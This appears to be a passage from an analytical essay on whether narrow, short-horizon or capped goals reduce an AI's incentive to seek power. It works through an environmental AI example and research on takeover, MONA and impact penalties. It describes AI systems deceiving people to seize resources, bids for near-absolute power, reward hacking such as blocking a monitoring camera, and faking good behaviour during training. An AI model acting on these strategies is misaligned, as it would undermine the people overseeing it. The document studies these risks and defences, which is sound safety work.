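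A more general objection is that multiplying the value an agent places on every outcome and action by 100 changes none of its choices. In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI would seek power depends on the value of success, the value of failure, the best available alternative and the AI's dislike of what it would have to do along the way. Suppose an AI could deceive a land registry to gain control of a site. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, and is worth 140 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Behaving honestly is worth 60, and the AI's aversion to deception subtracts 20 from the value of the attempt. The attempt is therefore worth 70 − 20 = 50, which is less than 60, so the AI behaves honestly.

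If the AI cares about a hundred such sites and every number grows a hundredfold, it still behaves, because behaving is worth 6,000 and the attempt is worth 5,000. But if its aversion to deception stays at 20, the attempt is worth 6,980 and the AI goes ahead. Scope therefore matters only when some cost, scruple or probability does not grow with the stakes, and a fixed scruple is the worrying case. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an agent that could value achieving its goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity, and questions whether anyone will deploy agents so badly misaligned.

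### Goals that need every region to hold

Some goals, such as "let no species die out anywhere", fail if they fail in even one region, however well the others do. If such a goal is met in each of n regions independently with probability p, the chance that it is met in all of them is pⁿ.

| Chance that each region holds | One region | 100 regions | 1,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
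| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Raising each region's chance of holding from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success for an AI protecting a single wetland. For an AI with a global goal that requires all of a hundred regions to hold, it adds 54 points. The global AI would therefore be willing to give up about 60 times as large a share of its goal's full value to get the improvement. Under the additive model, the expected share of regions that hold rises by 0.9 points however many regions there are.

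A goal that requires every region to hold also favours complete control over partial control. Suppose that each of a hundred regions has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, and that the AI can make a region perfectly safe by taking charge of it. Taking charge of the first region raises the chance that all hold by about 0.0003 percentage points, while taking charge of the last, once the other 99 are safe, raises it by 10 points. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to take control if it could secure every region, but almost no reason to start if it could secure only half.

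Perrings, Williamson and colleagues (2002), in *Biological invasion risks and the public good*, describe the exclusion and control of invasive species as a "weakest-link" public good, meaning that everyone depends on the least effective provider. If one port fails to inspect its cargo, a species that every other port has stopped can still get in. This gives an environmental AI a reason to gain influence everywhere, but the influence could take the form of help. The paper recommends changing people's incentives and building institutions that support the weakest members of global society, and an AI could follow the same course by paying for inspectors where there are none.

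The figure of 37 per cent is correct only if the regions fail independently. If all the regions held or failed together, the chance that all hold would be 99 per cent, the same as for one region. Real droughts and invasions fall somewhere between these two cases, and the failure of one region can raise the risk to others, as in the tipping cascades that climate researchers study.

A goal that tolerates a few failures is much less fragile. If up to five of the hundred regions can fail, and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, the goal is met more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Goal C tolerates failures in this way, because a good year in the Congo can make up for a bad one in Borneo. A wider goal can even be easier to achieve than a narrower one. A species that lives in three wetlands, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving in each, has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving in at least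 one, so "keep this species alive" is more likely to succeed than "keep it in this wetland".

*Achieving Conservation when Opportunity Costs Are High* compared reserve plans for the whole province of Alberta, Canada, with plans in which each region had to meet every target itself. The regional plans had opportunity costs (the value of the other uses given up) up to four times as high, because they could not substitute cheaper land elsewhere. Their reserves were also more scattered and less well connected. Substitution has limits, according to the paper, because planners who define ecosystems too broadly will protect the wrong things. Even so, a planetary goal that allows substitution could need fewer resources than a collection of local goals covering the same area.

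### Dependence on other actors

The plant-clearing AI needs the cooperation of a landowner and perhaps a few neighbours. An AI pursuing goal D depends on nearly 200 governments and on millions of farmers, fishing crews and companies, many of whom could undo part of its work.

Antarctica provides a small example. According to *International Response under the Antarctic Treaty System*, in most successful eradications of non-native plants there, researchers from one country quickly removed one or a few plants from a single place. A non-native fly on King George Island has been extending its range and is a harder problem, and the paper discusses when the Treaty's members should act jointly.

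Local goals can also depend on what others do. On the Japanese island of Okinawa, a programme against the invasive browsing ant had to account for US military facilities, which occupy about 15 per cent of the land and from which the ants could return. *Maximum effect with minimum impact* describes the US Army garrison's control work, which began about eight months later, as a key contribution to the programme's success. A goal of planetary scope depends on many more such neighbours.

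It also removes an easy way of settling with them. An AI pursuing goal B could persuade a developer to drain the next valley instead, but under goal D that damage would still be a loss. An AI pursuing goal D would have to reduce the demand for drained land, which means influencing many more people.

As the number of actors grows, authority over all of them becomes more valuable, because one binding rule could replace hundreds of separate agreements. It also becomes harder to get, because more parties would notice the attempt and resist it. The incentive to seek authority grows only if its value rises faster than the chance of getting it falls.

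Such authority need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, power is plausibly at least partly rivalrous, so an agent that seeks it will disempower others to some extent. A planetary environmental goal conflicts with what coal miners and tuna fishers want, as well as the farmer upstream, so more of the power that would serve it would come at someone else's expense.

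### Other regions as raw material

An AI with a local goal may still have a reason to take resources from the rest of the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares analyse this case with their model of a universe divided into regions.

1. The agent divides its pool of resources among the regions. It cannot use the same resource in two regions at once.
2. The resources in each region determine which actions are possible there. Lowering the water level might require a pump, for example.
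3. The chosen action and the region's present state determine the region's next state.
4. The action also consumes, preserves or produces resources, and whatever is left returns to the pool.

The agent continues until it chooses to halt, and it picks the feasible plan with the highest total utility. Because only the final state counts and there is no discounting, the model separates scope from goal horizon better than the Markov decision process does.

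The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a series of actions in one region that replaces the resources it uses and produces extra ones. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region (theorem 1). This result is weak because another plan that leaves the region alone might be just as good. But if the extra resources would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes them (theorem 2).

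Theorem 3 extends this to regions the agent cares about. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region. Every best plan still takes resources from it if

gain elsewhere > Δ.

For an AI with goal B, Δ is zero everywhere except in the wetland, so any gain is enough for the theorem to require taking resources from another region. If felling a distant forest would provide resources for work worth 0.3 in the wetland, the AI fells it. Under goal D, the forest's condition also has value, perhaps up to 1, so the theorem no longer requires the AI to fell it for a gain of 0.3. If the gain were 1.5, every best plan would take resources from the forest under either goal. A planetary goal therefore gives each region some protection, but only up to the value the AI places on it.

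A planetary goal also creates far more uses for resources, and a toy example in the paper lets us count them. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants the bits in the regions it values to be 1. It can permanently destroy any bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent that is indifferent to one region and values all the others burns practically all of the first region if the others contain at least as many 0s as the first has bits.

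An agent with a narrow goal doesn't meet that condition. One example has 100 regions of 100 bits each, with half the bits set to 0 and half to 1, and an agent that starts with no energy and stops when it has nothing more to gain.

| | Agent values one region | Agent values all 100 regions equally |
|---|---|---|
| Bits it turns into 1s | 50 | 2,500 |
| Bits it burns | 50, all in other regions | 2,500 |
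| 1s it destroys | up to 50 | none |
| Bits it leaves alone | 9,900 | 5,000 |

The agent with the planetary goal changes 50 times as many bits, but it burns only 0s. The agent with the local goal needs very little, but has no reason to care what it destroys to get it. This illustrates the paper's general lesson that an agent strips a region it has no preferences about whenever doing so yields net resources, and interferes heavily in a region it has preferences about. In the example, widening the goal greatly increases the agent's reason to manage the world but makes it less willing to ruin any particular part of it.

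People live in these regions, and what they want has no weight in either goal. An AI pursuing Goal D values a region for its wildlife, so it might value a wheat field mainly for the grassland it could become. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about their toy universe, where human preferences go unsatisfied whether the agent burns the region people live in or rearranges it.

How far the theorems apply to a real AI depends on what it must use up or risk to extract resources. The paper argues that stripping the Earth would probably yield more resources than it used, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in living matter. An AI that people can still stop, though, would also risk lawsuits, sabotage and shutdown. The paper accepts that trading with people could be the easiest way to get resources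 from them as long as the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An AI with a local goal may also have ecological reasons to keep other places intact, which the model leaves out. For example, an AI protecting a wetland may need the forest upstream to keep it wet.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney shows that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without some knowledge of its goals, but that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position could be better, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because the value of a position changes smoothly with the options it offers. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already very good without it or they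 would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. It may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of near-absolute power.

This result does not depend on scope, since it holds even for an AI that cares only about one wetland. But scope can affect whether an AI falls under the exception for agents whose prospects are already good. Suppose a successful bid for near-absolute power guarantees the AI's goal, and a failed bid guarantees that the goal fails. If the AI cares about nothing else, the bid is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds the goal's chance of success without it. For one wetland that is 99 per cent safe, that threshold is 99 per cent. For a goal that needs a hundred such regions to hold, it falls to 37 per cent if the risks to each region are independent. If the AI instead scores itself by the share of regions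 that hold, the threshold is 99 per cent again. Planetary scope therefore makes a risky bid more attractive only when losing one or a few regions would defeat the whole goal.

A planetary goal also makes near-absolute power more useful. For an AI pursuing goal B, control over the wetland and the main threats to it would be as good as control over everything. An AI pursuing goal D would need something close to worldwide control for the same assurance. The goal itself doesn't make that power easier to get. That depends on the AI's abilities and reach compared with everyone else's. But an AI with a planetary goal is likely to have more reach, because anyone who asks an AI to look after the world's forests will probably give it satellite data, a large budget and access to many governments. These resources could make near-absolute power a more realistic prospect.

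Carlsmith argues that an AI able to take over the world easily and in many different ways would need only some expected benefit to have a reason to do so. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could choose a method it had no scruples about. Even a goal about one wetland might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith considers it plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position, but not at all obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help restrain it. If they made a takeover possible but risky, the size of the benefit would matter much more, and so would the scope of the goal.

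## The case that short, local or capped goals remove most of the incentive

If long-term, wide-area goals strengthen the incentive to seek power, then short, local goals should weaken it. The case for narrowing a goal holds even if some incentive remains, as long as ordinary risks, scruples and other drawbacks outweigh it.

Some writers who worry about power-seeking already accept part of this argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that future AI systems may seek power, but it bases the warning on broadly-scoped goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann set aside goals as small as fetching coffee and focus on those that make power useful on larger scales and for longer.

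Breadth is a matter of degree. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and many now seek it from strangers across the world or from later generations. The paper also counts a goal as broader if it still applies when an agent could achieve it to an extreme extent. A designer can therefore narrow a goal by capping it, shortening its time horizon or confining it to one place.

### Carlsmith's conditions and the break-even point

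In the 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith groups the conditions under three headings.

- **Agency.** The AI makes plans and carries them through, and the plans it considers include ones for gaining power against its operators' wishes.
- **Motivation.** It cares about outcomes in the world, far enough ahead to get the power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** All things considered, trying to gain the power looks better to the AI than its best alternative.

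A short goal can fail the motivation condition. The break-even formula for building capacity implies that preparation is worthwhile only if the goal lasts longer than the preparation takes, even if preparing would make the AI's work a thousand times faster.

Gathering power is a waste if the goal ends before the break-even point. An AI that had six months to clear weeds and spent the first five tripling its speed would clear half as many as one that started clearing at once.

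This protection depends on how quickly the AI can gain power. If a more capable AI could triple its speed in two weeks, the break-even point would fall to three weeks, so the six-month goal would justify the effort. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* likewise argues that how short a time is safe depends on what an AI can do in that time.

Even with enough time, an AI may gain too little from power to outweigh its scruples. Suppose an AI expects to clear 95 per cent of the weeds by honest work, and each percentage point is worth 1 to it. More power could add at most 5. If the AI counts deceiving someone as a loss of 5, it has no reason to do so, even if the deception were certain to work. In the earlier hundred-year example, building capacity raised the total from 100 to 285, so a loss of 5 would hardly matter.

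### Shorter time horizons

A designer can shorten an AI's horizon with a low discount factor or an episode limit, a recurring end date such as the end of each working day.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to agents with almost any goal, but it makes an exception for myopic agents. An agent doesn't take that disadvantage into account if its planning horizon is shorter than the time needed to achieve its goal. The paper also discusses Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of bounded services, each of which does one task and carries no goal over to the next. It concedes that its argument applies only where goals persist, though it points to market pressure in favour of persistent agents.

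An episode limit has to apply to what the AI values, not only to how long the program runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes episodes from sessions, which are continuous periods of interaction with a user. One episode can span several sessions if the system's state persists between them. Restarting the wetland's AI every morning would therefore not give it a one-day horizon if it kept its notes and continued with the same plan. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that an AI that runs only briefly could still care about later outcomes and launch new copies of itself to pursue them, much as people leave work to the next generation.

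A short horizon also makes a bad goal easier to detect. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann compare two AI systems that have picked up the wrong goal during training. A system whose goal concerns only immediate results acts on that goal straight away, and training corrects the goal. A system that plans ahead can behave well during training so that its trainers leave its goal unchanged, then pursue that goal afterwards.

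### MONA: myopic training with human approval

Myopia leads to bad long-term decisions. A wetland manager who cared only about today would never plant anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way around this problem in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

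reward for this step + approval for this step.

The approval is an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. The overseer rates the action without looking at its actual results, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from what happened to work in training.

Suppose flooding a meadow in spring brings rare birds two years later. Ordinary training would teach the AI to flood the meadow because higher rewards followed, while MONA would teach it to do so because an ecologist rated flooding highly. If moving the bird-counting equipment to the best corner of the site also led to higher rewards, ordinary training would encourage that too, but MONA would encourage it only if the ecologist approved.

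Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick *multi-step reward hacking*, a strategy that needs at least two steps and scores well in a way the designers would not want. Their theorem 3.1 describes which parts of the world an agent has an incentive to control, meaning controlling them would raise its score. Under ordinary training, these include every later state and reward, while under MONA they include only the state, reward and approval of the current step. The proof follows chains of cause and effect from the action to the score. MONA leaves later rewards out of the score, so no chain passes through later steps.

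The researchers compared the two methods on three tests, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | What the agent learned from ordinary training | What it learned from MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write test cases for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | To write code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | To hint at the nationality in the rewrite | To decide without using nationality |
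| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera with a box and then score twice | To push in one box |

The first two tests used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training rarely triggered a penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

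In the camera test, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to succeed, and at still longer horizons it learned to block the camera. Even when the approval was very inaccurate, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

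This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can create an incentive to interfere with oversight. But the camera test took place in a toy grid world, the other two tests lasted only two steps, and none of them gave the agent a way to gather resources or resist shutdown.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. They think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

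The AI could still gain by misleading the ecologist about the action it is proposing. If a single step were "manage the wetland for a year", the AI could do a great deal of harm before anyone rated its work. The approval must also stay independent of results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the outcome as the approval, the hidden hints came back. They also could not prove that myopic training rules out every multi-step trick, since an agent might complete the first part of one by accident.

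### Limiting scope and limiting reach

A designer can limit the scope of an AI's goals, for example to one wetland, or limit its reach, for example by giving it control of the sluice gates but no internet connection. The first limit shapes the AI's motives, which Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, and the second shapes its options, which he calls *option control*. A designer can use either without the other.

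| | Can act only at the wetland | Can act anywhere online |
|---|---|---|
| **Values one wetland** | Few uses for outside power and few ways to get it | Few uses for outside power, but no reason to spare the places it takes resources from |
| **Values every wetland** | Many uses for outside power, so a reason to extend its reach | Many uses for outside power and many ways to get it |

Narrow scope lowers the gain from outside power. In the earlier example, a seat on an advisory board was worth having only for an AI that cared about more than 20 regions, so an AI that cared about one would not seek it. But narrow scope doesn't protect other regions, because the AI gives them no value. Limiting the AI's reach does protect them, for as long as the limit holds.

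*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares limits on an AI's reach to the precautions an employer takes with a contractor called Bob. Both men want money for themselves, but this need not cause trouble if the employer pays Bob and keeps him out of the company bank account. If Bob were a good enough hacker, the precaution could fail without the employer knowing. Designers can therefore limit an AI's skills as well, so that an AI expert in hydrology, for example, is poor at hacking and persuasion. This makes the AI less adaptable, so a project may need several specialised systems, which are harder to coordinate and may together behave like one general agent.

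One design limits an AI in both reach and time. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents this design as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, and the same researchers develop it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

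1. The AI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the AI has already received all the reward for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore cannot help it get more reward.

Each limit makes up for a weakness in the other. A sealed room alone would leave the AI with a reason to persuade the operator to act outside it, and an episode limit alone would let the AI seize anything that would be useful before the deadline.

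The design would severely limit environmental work. The AI could draft a management plan for the operator in the room to score, but it could not open a sluice gate during an episode or be rewarded for how the birds fared. Nobody could run the design as it stands, because the AI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The safety result also depends on an assumption about how the AI models the world, and holds only once the AI has learned that outside events don't affect its reward.

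### Capped goals and aspirations

An AI told to remove as much of the plant as possible can nearly always use another boat, while one told to remove 90 per cent has no use for another once it is sure of reaching that cap. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the cap could still use more resources to become surer of success, but an agent can be designed not to maximise at all.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe such an agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user chooses one or more measurable quantities and sets a range, called an *aspiration*, for their expected totals. The agent acts so that the expected totals fall inside the range.

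An AI might have the goal "keep this fishery's stock between 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes" and set a catch quota each year for several years. Its aspiration is for the expected stock at the end to be within this range. The AI first works backwards from the final year to find the lowest and highest expected stock it could still achieve after each decision. The results for this year's decision might look like this.

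| This year's quota | Expected final stock still achievable (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|
| No fishing | 55 to 90 |
| Medium | 35 to 70 |
| High | 10 to 45 |

Each year, the algorithm then works roughly as follows.

1. It picks a candidate quota by any method the designers like, including chance.
2. If the aspiration doesn't fit inside the range achievable after that quota, it shifts the aspiration up or down until it does, shrinking it if necessary.
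3. If it had to shift the aspiration, it also picks a quota that errs in the opposite direction. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the original aspiration.
4. It sets the chosen quota, observes the stock and repeats the process with the updated aspiration.

If the candidate is the medium quota, 40–60 already fits and the AI sets that quota. If the candidate is no fishing, the aspiration shifts up to 55–75. Suppose the counterweight is a high quota, whose aspiration shifts down to 25–45. The AI must then choose between no fishing and the high quota with equal probability to bring the average back to 40–60.

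An AI told to maximise the stock would stop all fishing, and it could use power over other fleets to raise the stock above 90,000 tonnes. Such power would also widen the range that the aspiration-based agent could achieve, currently 10,000 to 90,000 tonnes, but that agent doesn't need it because its target is already within the range.

The choice between no fishing and a high quota also shows a weakness in the guarantee, which covers only the average. A stock that ends at 65,000 tonnes half the time and 35,000 the other half averages 50,000 without ever ending between the two levels. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low, which here would mean choosing the medium quota.

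Their method can also set targets for the probability of an event. The designers could record whether the stock has ever left the range, and set a target of at most 5 per cent for the chance that it does. That is closer to what "keep" means in a maintenance goal, and an agent that had reached 4 per cent would have no need to lower it further. However, the target has to be realistic. If bad weather made the chance at least 10 per cent under every ordinary quota, the only way to reach 5 per cent might be to take control of rival fleets, and an aspiration-based agent that could do this would do it.

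The basic algorithm doesn't make the agent avoid power, since an action that increases its power may meet the target as well as any other. Dima and colleagues propose further criteria for picking the candidate action. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it tried, and steers it away from positions where it could make the environment very unpredictable. Another favours what people usually do in the same situation. They suggest only making low-scoring actions more likely, because fully minimising these measures would bring back the problems of maximisation.

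The method assumes a finite model of the fishery in which the agent can observe everything relevant and no state ever recurs. Including the date in the state prevents recurrence, but full observation is harder to achieve because fish are hard to count. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent managing a single quantity could learn what it needs by trial and error instead.

A cap on reward may also fail to produce the intended behaviour in a system that learns. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also received a bounded reward for relieving simulated "needs", such as the need to explore. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, and a later check of 200 layouts found that a successful route could earn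 more on every one. But only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a further experiment, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run.

A fishery AI might similarly learn to adjust the sonar readings instead of the quotas. Metoyer's agents became useless but not powerful, so the result suggests that capped rewards may not produce useful work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a cap reduces the incentive to seek power.

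### Whether short-horizon systems can do valuable work

Narrow goals will do little for safety if people need AI systems with broad ones. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith considers this problem for AI safety research, much of which he thinks AI systems could do as fairly short tasks, such as running brief experiments, looking for bugs, or writing papers for people and other AI systems to review.

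Short-horizon systems might help with long projects. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion could propose one step at a time. If the person can recognise good steps but not think of them, the AI earns the most reward by proposing good ones. The project lasts more than a year, but the AI places no value on its completion. MONA relies on the same difference between judging a plan and producing one.

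Goal B could work this way. An AI would draft a plan for each season, ecologists would check it, and the organisation that employed them would do the hundred-year planning. This leaves open how much conservation work can be divided into steps that people can check.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for doubt. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a long-term one. Short-term planners may also not compete well with AI trained directly on long-term goals.

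He also doubts that all the tasks people want are short. The 2025 essay's examples of longer ones include helping a company grow over five years and managing someone's retirement savings. But he sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems with unlimited horizons, the setting where Turner and colleagues' results about avoiding shutdown are strongest.

People may want an AI to take account of the distant future even during a short task. A company that trains an AI to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. Similarly, an AI that clears weeds this season should not choose a herbicide that will poison the drinking water decades later. Making the AI itself care about such harms would bring back a long goal horizon. Carlsmith suggests that people could instead judge the long-term effects of the AI's proposals themselves, but he thinks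 they may well train AI systems to have long-term goals even for work that doesn't require them.

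## The case that narrowing a goal leaves much of the incentive

An AI with a narrow goal may still find power useful if power is easy to get, or if the AI is never quite sure that it has finished. It may also have learned a wider goal than the one its designers wrote down. So even goal A, clearing a plant from one wetland in one season, could give an AI more incentive to seek power than its narrow scope suggests.

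### Power that is quick to get

A short horizon protects against power-seeking only if power takes a long time to gain. In the break-even formula, T > mn/(m − 1), the minimum horizon that justifies building capacity first is proportional to n, the time the building takes. If the AI can triple its working rate (m = 3) in a week, any goal lasting more than ten and a half days justifies building first.

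Goal A lasts about 26 weeks. An AI that could triple its clearing rate in a week would do 75 weeks' worth of clearing in the remaining 25, so it would have good reason to build first. A designer who relies on a deadline therefore has to know the fastest way the AI could gain power, including ways nobody has thought of.

Heavy discounting has the same weakness. For an endless goal, building first is better when mγⁿ > 1. If tripling the rate (m = 3) takes one step (n = 1), γ only has to exceed one third, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.5 steps. Bostrom argues similarly that an agent that discounts the future and can expand no faster than light would always find expansion worthwhile. It places almost no value today on resources it will collect in 100 million years, but it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe at that time by the same factor. A low γ deters only projects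 that use resources well before they bring benefits.

Some short tasks have no deadline but reward speed. If a job would take W weeks at the original rate, spending n weeks building first and then working m times as fast finishes it in n + W/m weeks. This is sooner when W > mn/(m − 1), which is the break-even formula with the size of the job in place of the horizon. With a week of building and a tripled rate, a three-week job takes two weeks, but a one-week job takes one and a third.

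Designers can respond by limiting the AI's reach, so that it gains power more slowly, or by limiting the available resources, so that there is less power to gain. The table gives the shortest goal for which building first is worthwhile.

| Effect on the AI's working rate | Power takes 1 week to get | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent faster | 11 weeks | 88 weeks | 220 weeks |
| 3 times as fast | 1.5 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
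| 10 times as fast | 1.1 weeks | 8.9 weeks | 22 weeks |

Suppose the AI needs the landowner's permission for every extra boat and waits eight weeks for an answer. Over a 26-week season, waiting would still be worthwhile if the extra boats tripled its rate, but not if they improved it by 10 per cent. If permission took 20 weeks, even tripling the rate would not justify the wait.

The physical nature of the work also weakens the incentive to acquire computers. An AI with an internet connection might rent more of them within minutes, but they would help only with planning, not with pulling up weeds. If better planning made the clearing 2 per cent faster, a week spent getting computers would save time overall only if the job would otherwise take more than 51 weeks. Money is a harder case, because an AI could use it to get boats and hire workers within days. The argument from quick acquisition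 is also stronger for work that is mostly digital, such as monitoring the world's forests for goal C.

Better technology could weaken these protections. Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become much easier as technology matures, which would shorten n. A limit on reach also works only if the AI can't get around it. If the AI could bypass the landowner in a day by forging a permit, the eight-week wait would do little to reduce its incentive.

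### Doubt that the task is finished

Bostrom argues that an AI with a capped goal may not stop when it reaches the cap. His example is an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each round of checks adds less expected utility than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue if no other action is worth more to it.

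*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies the same reasoning to an agent that wants a single button to stay pressed. The agent would build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs. It would use up another star if doing so raised the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Although the goal concerns one small object, its narrow scope doesn't limit the resources that could serve it.

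Suppose an AI with goal A has removed every stem it can see and is 99 per cent sure that none is left. It can survey the wetland again, and if a plant has survived, the survey has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Surveying again therefore raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent, because the AI has a 0.9 per cent chance of finding a plant and removing it.

| Extra survey | Chance of success afterwards | Gain, as a share of the task's value | Worth doing if a survey costs nothing | Worth doing if it costs 0.5% of the task's value |
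|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% | 0.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 99.99% | 0.09% | Yes | No |
| Third | 99.999% | 0.009% | Yes | No |

If surveys subtract nothing from the task's value, the AI never stops surveying. If each survey subtracts half a per cent, it stops after one, and if each subtracts 1 per cent, it doesn't survey again. However many surveys the AI runs, together they can add at most 1 per cent of the task's value. So if taking a neighbour's equipment, for example, subtracted more than 1 per cent, the AI would no longer have this reason to take it. Bostrom's example includes the condition that there is "no relevant cost to the agent".

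People who remove invasive species also have to decide when to stop looking. *Invasive species eradication* reports that managers often declare success after two years without a sighting for animal pests, and after three to five years for weeds. It criticises these rules of thumb because they ignore the consequences of a mistake. Stopping too early lets the species spread again, and stopping too late wastes money on surveys. The best stopping time minimises the combined cost. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* calculates such a stopping time, and also when the chance that ants remain falls to 5 or 1 per cent.

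An AI could use either rule. A fixed threshold of 1 per cent would give it no reason to survey further once it was 99 per cent sure, unless it valued further certainty. But three to five years is much longer than one season. If goal A means that the plant must be gone for good, the AI can't confirm success by the deadline, and a goal that looked short would last for years.

If the goal instead concerns the state of the wetland on 30 September, the deadline does limit the checking. A survey in October has no value to the AI because it can't change whether the plant was there in September. Before the deadline, the AI could still use any resources it can get quickly.

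The remaining doubt also matters more when the task is hard. If ordinary methods had only a 60 per cent chance of removing the plant, extra resources could add up to 40 per cent of the task's value, and a penalty of 1 per cent would deter very little. Small penalties therefore work best on easy tasks. A narrow goal can still be very difficult, so narrowing a goal doesn't always make the remaining doubt small.

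### Whether designers can specify the cost

The AI's designers could penalize it for every dollar it spends, but it might then get help without spending money, for example by misleading volunteers. They need a penalty that covers side effects in general.

Turner proposes one in his thesis, under the name *attainable utility preservation*. The designers choose some auxiliary tasks that the AI hasn't been asked to do. They then reward it for its real task and subtract a penalty for changing how well it could do the others:

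score = task reward − λ × change in ability to do the auxiliary tasks

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily side effects count. For the wetland, the auxiliary tasks might include growing reeds, raising the water level and building a path. Pulling up one plant species would hardly affect the AI's ability to do these tasks. Poisoning the soil would reduce that ability, and buying the land upstream would increase it, so both would carry a penalty.

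Turner found that the method made agents behave cautiously in small grid worlds, even when the auxiliary tasks were random. It also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents there did no worse at their main task. Turner presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

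The penalty doesn't have to be precise to answer the argument from remaining doubt. Suppose the right penalty for buying the land upstream is 20 per cent of the task's value. If the designers set it ten times too low, it would still be 2 per cent, which is more than the 1 per cent the AI could gain.

Gaps in what the impact measure covers are a bigger problem than the size of the penalty. If the measure misses some way of gaining power, the AI incurs no penalty for using it, and a gain of 0.9 per cent is enough to make it attractive. Arbital warns that when designers block one unwanted plan, the AI may switch to the most similar plan they didn't block. If they reward an AI for having an off switch, for example, it might build other agents without one. The article accepts that an AI would probably take only the minimum it needed if it had both an impact penalty and a goal it could satisfy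 with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time. But it describes this as a special case that takes deliberate engineering, and says a failed attempt would leave the incentive in place.

### Agents that settle for good enough

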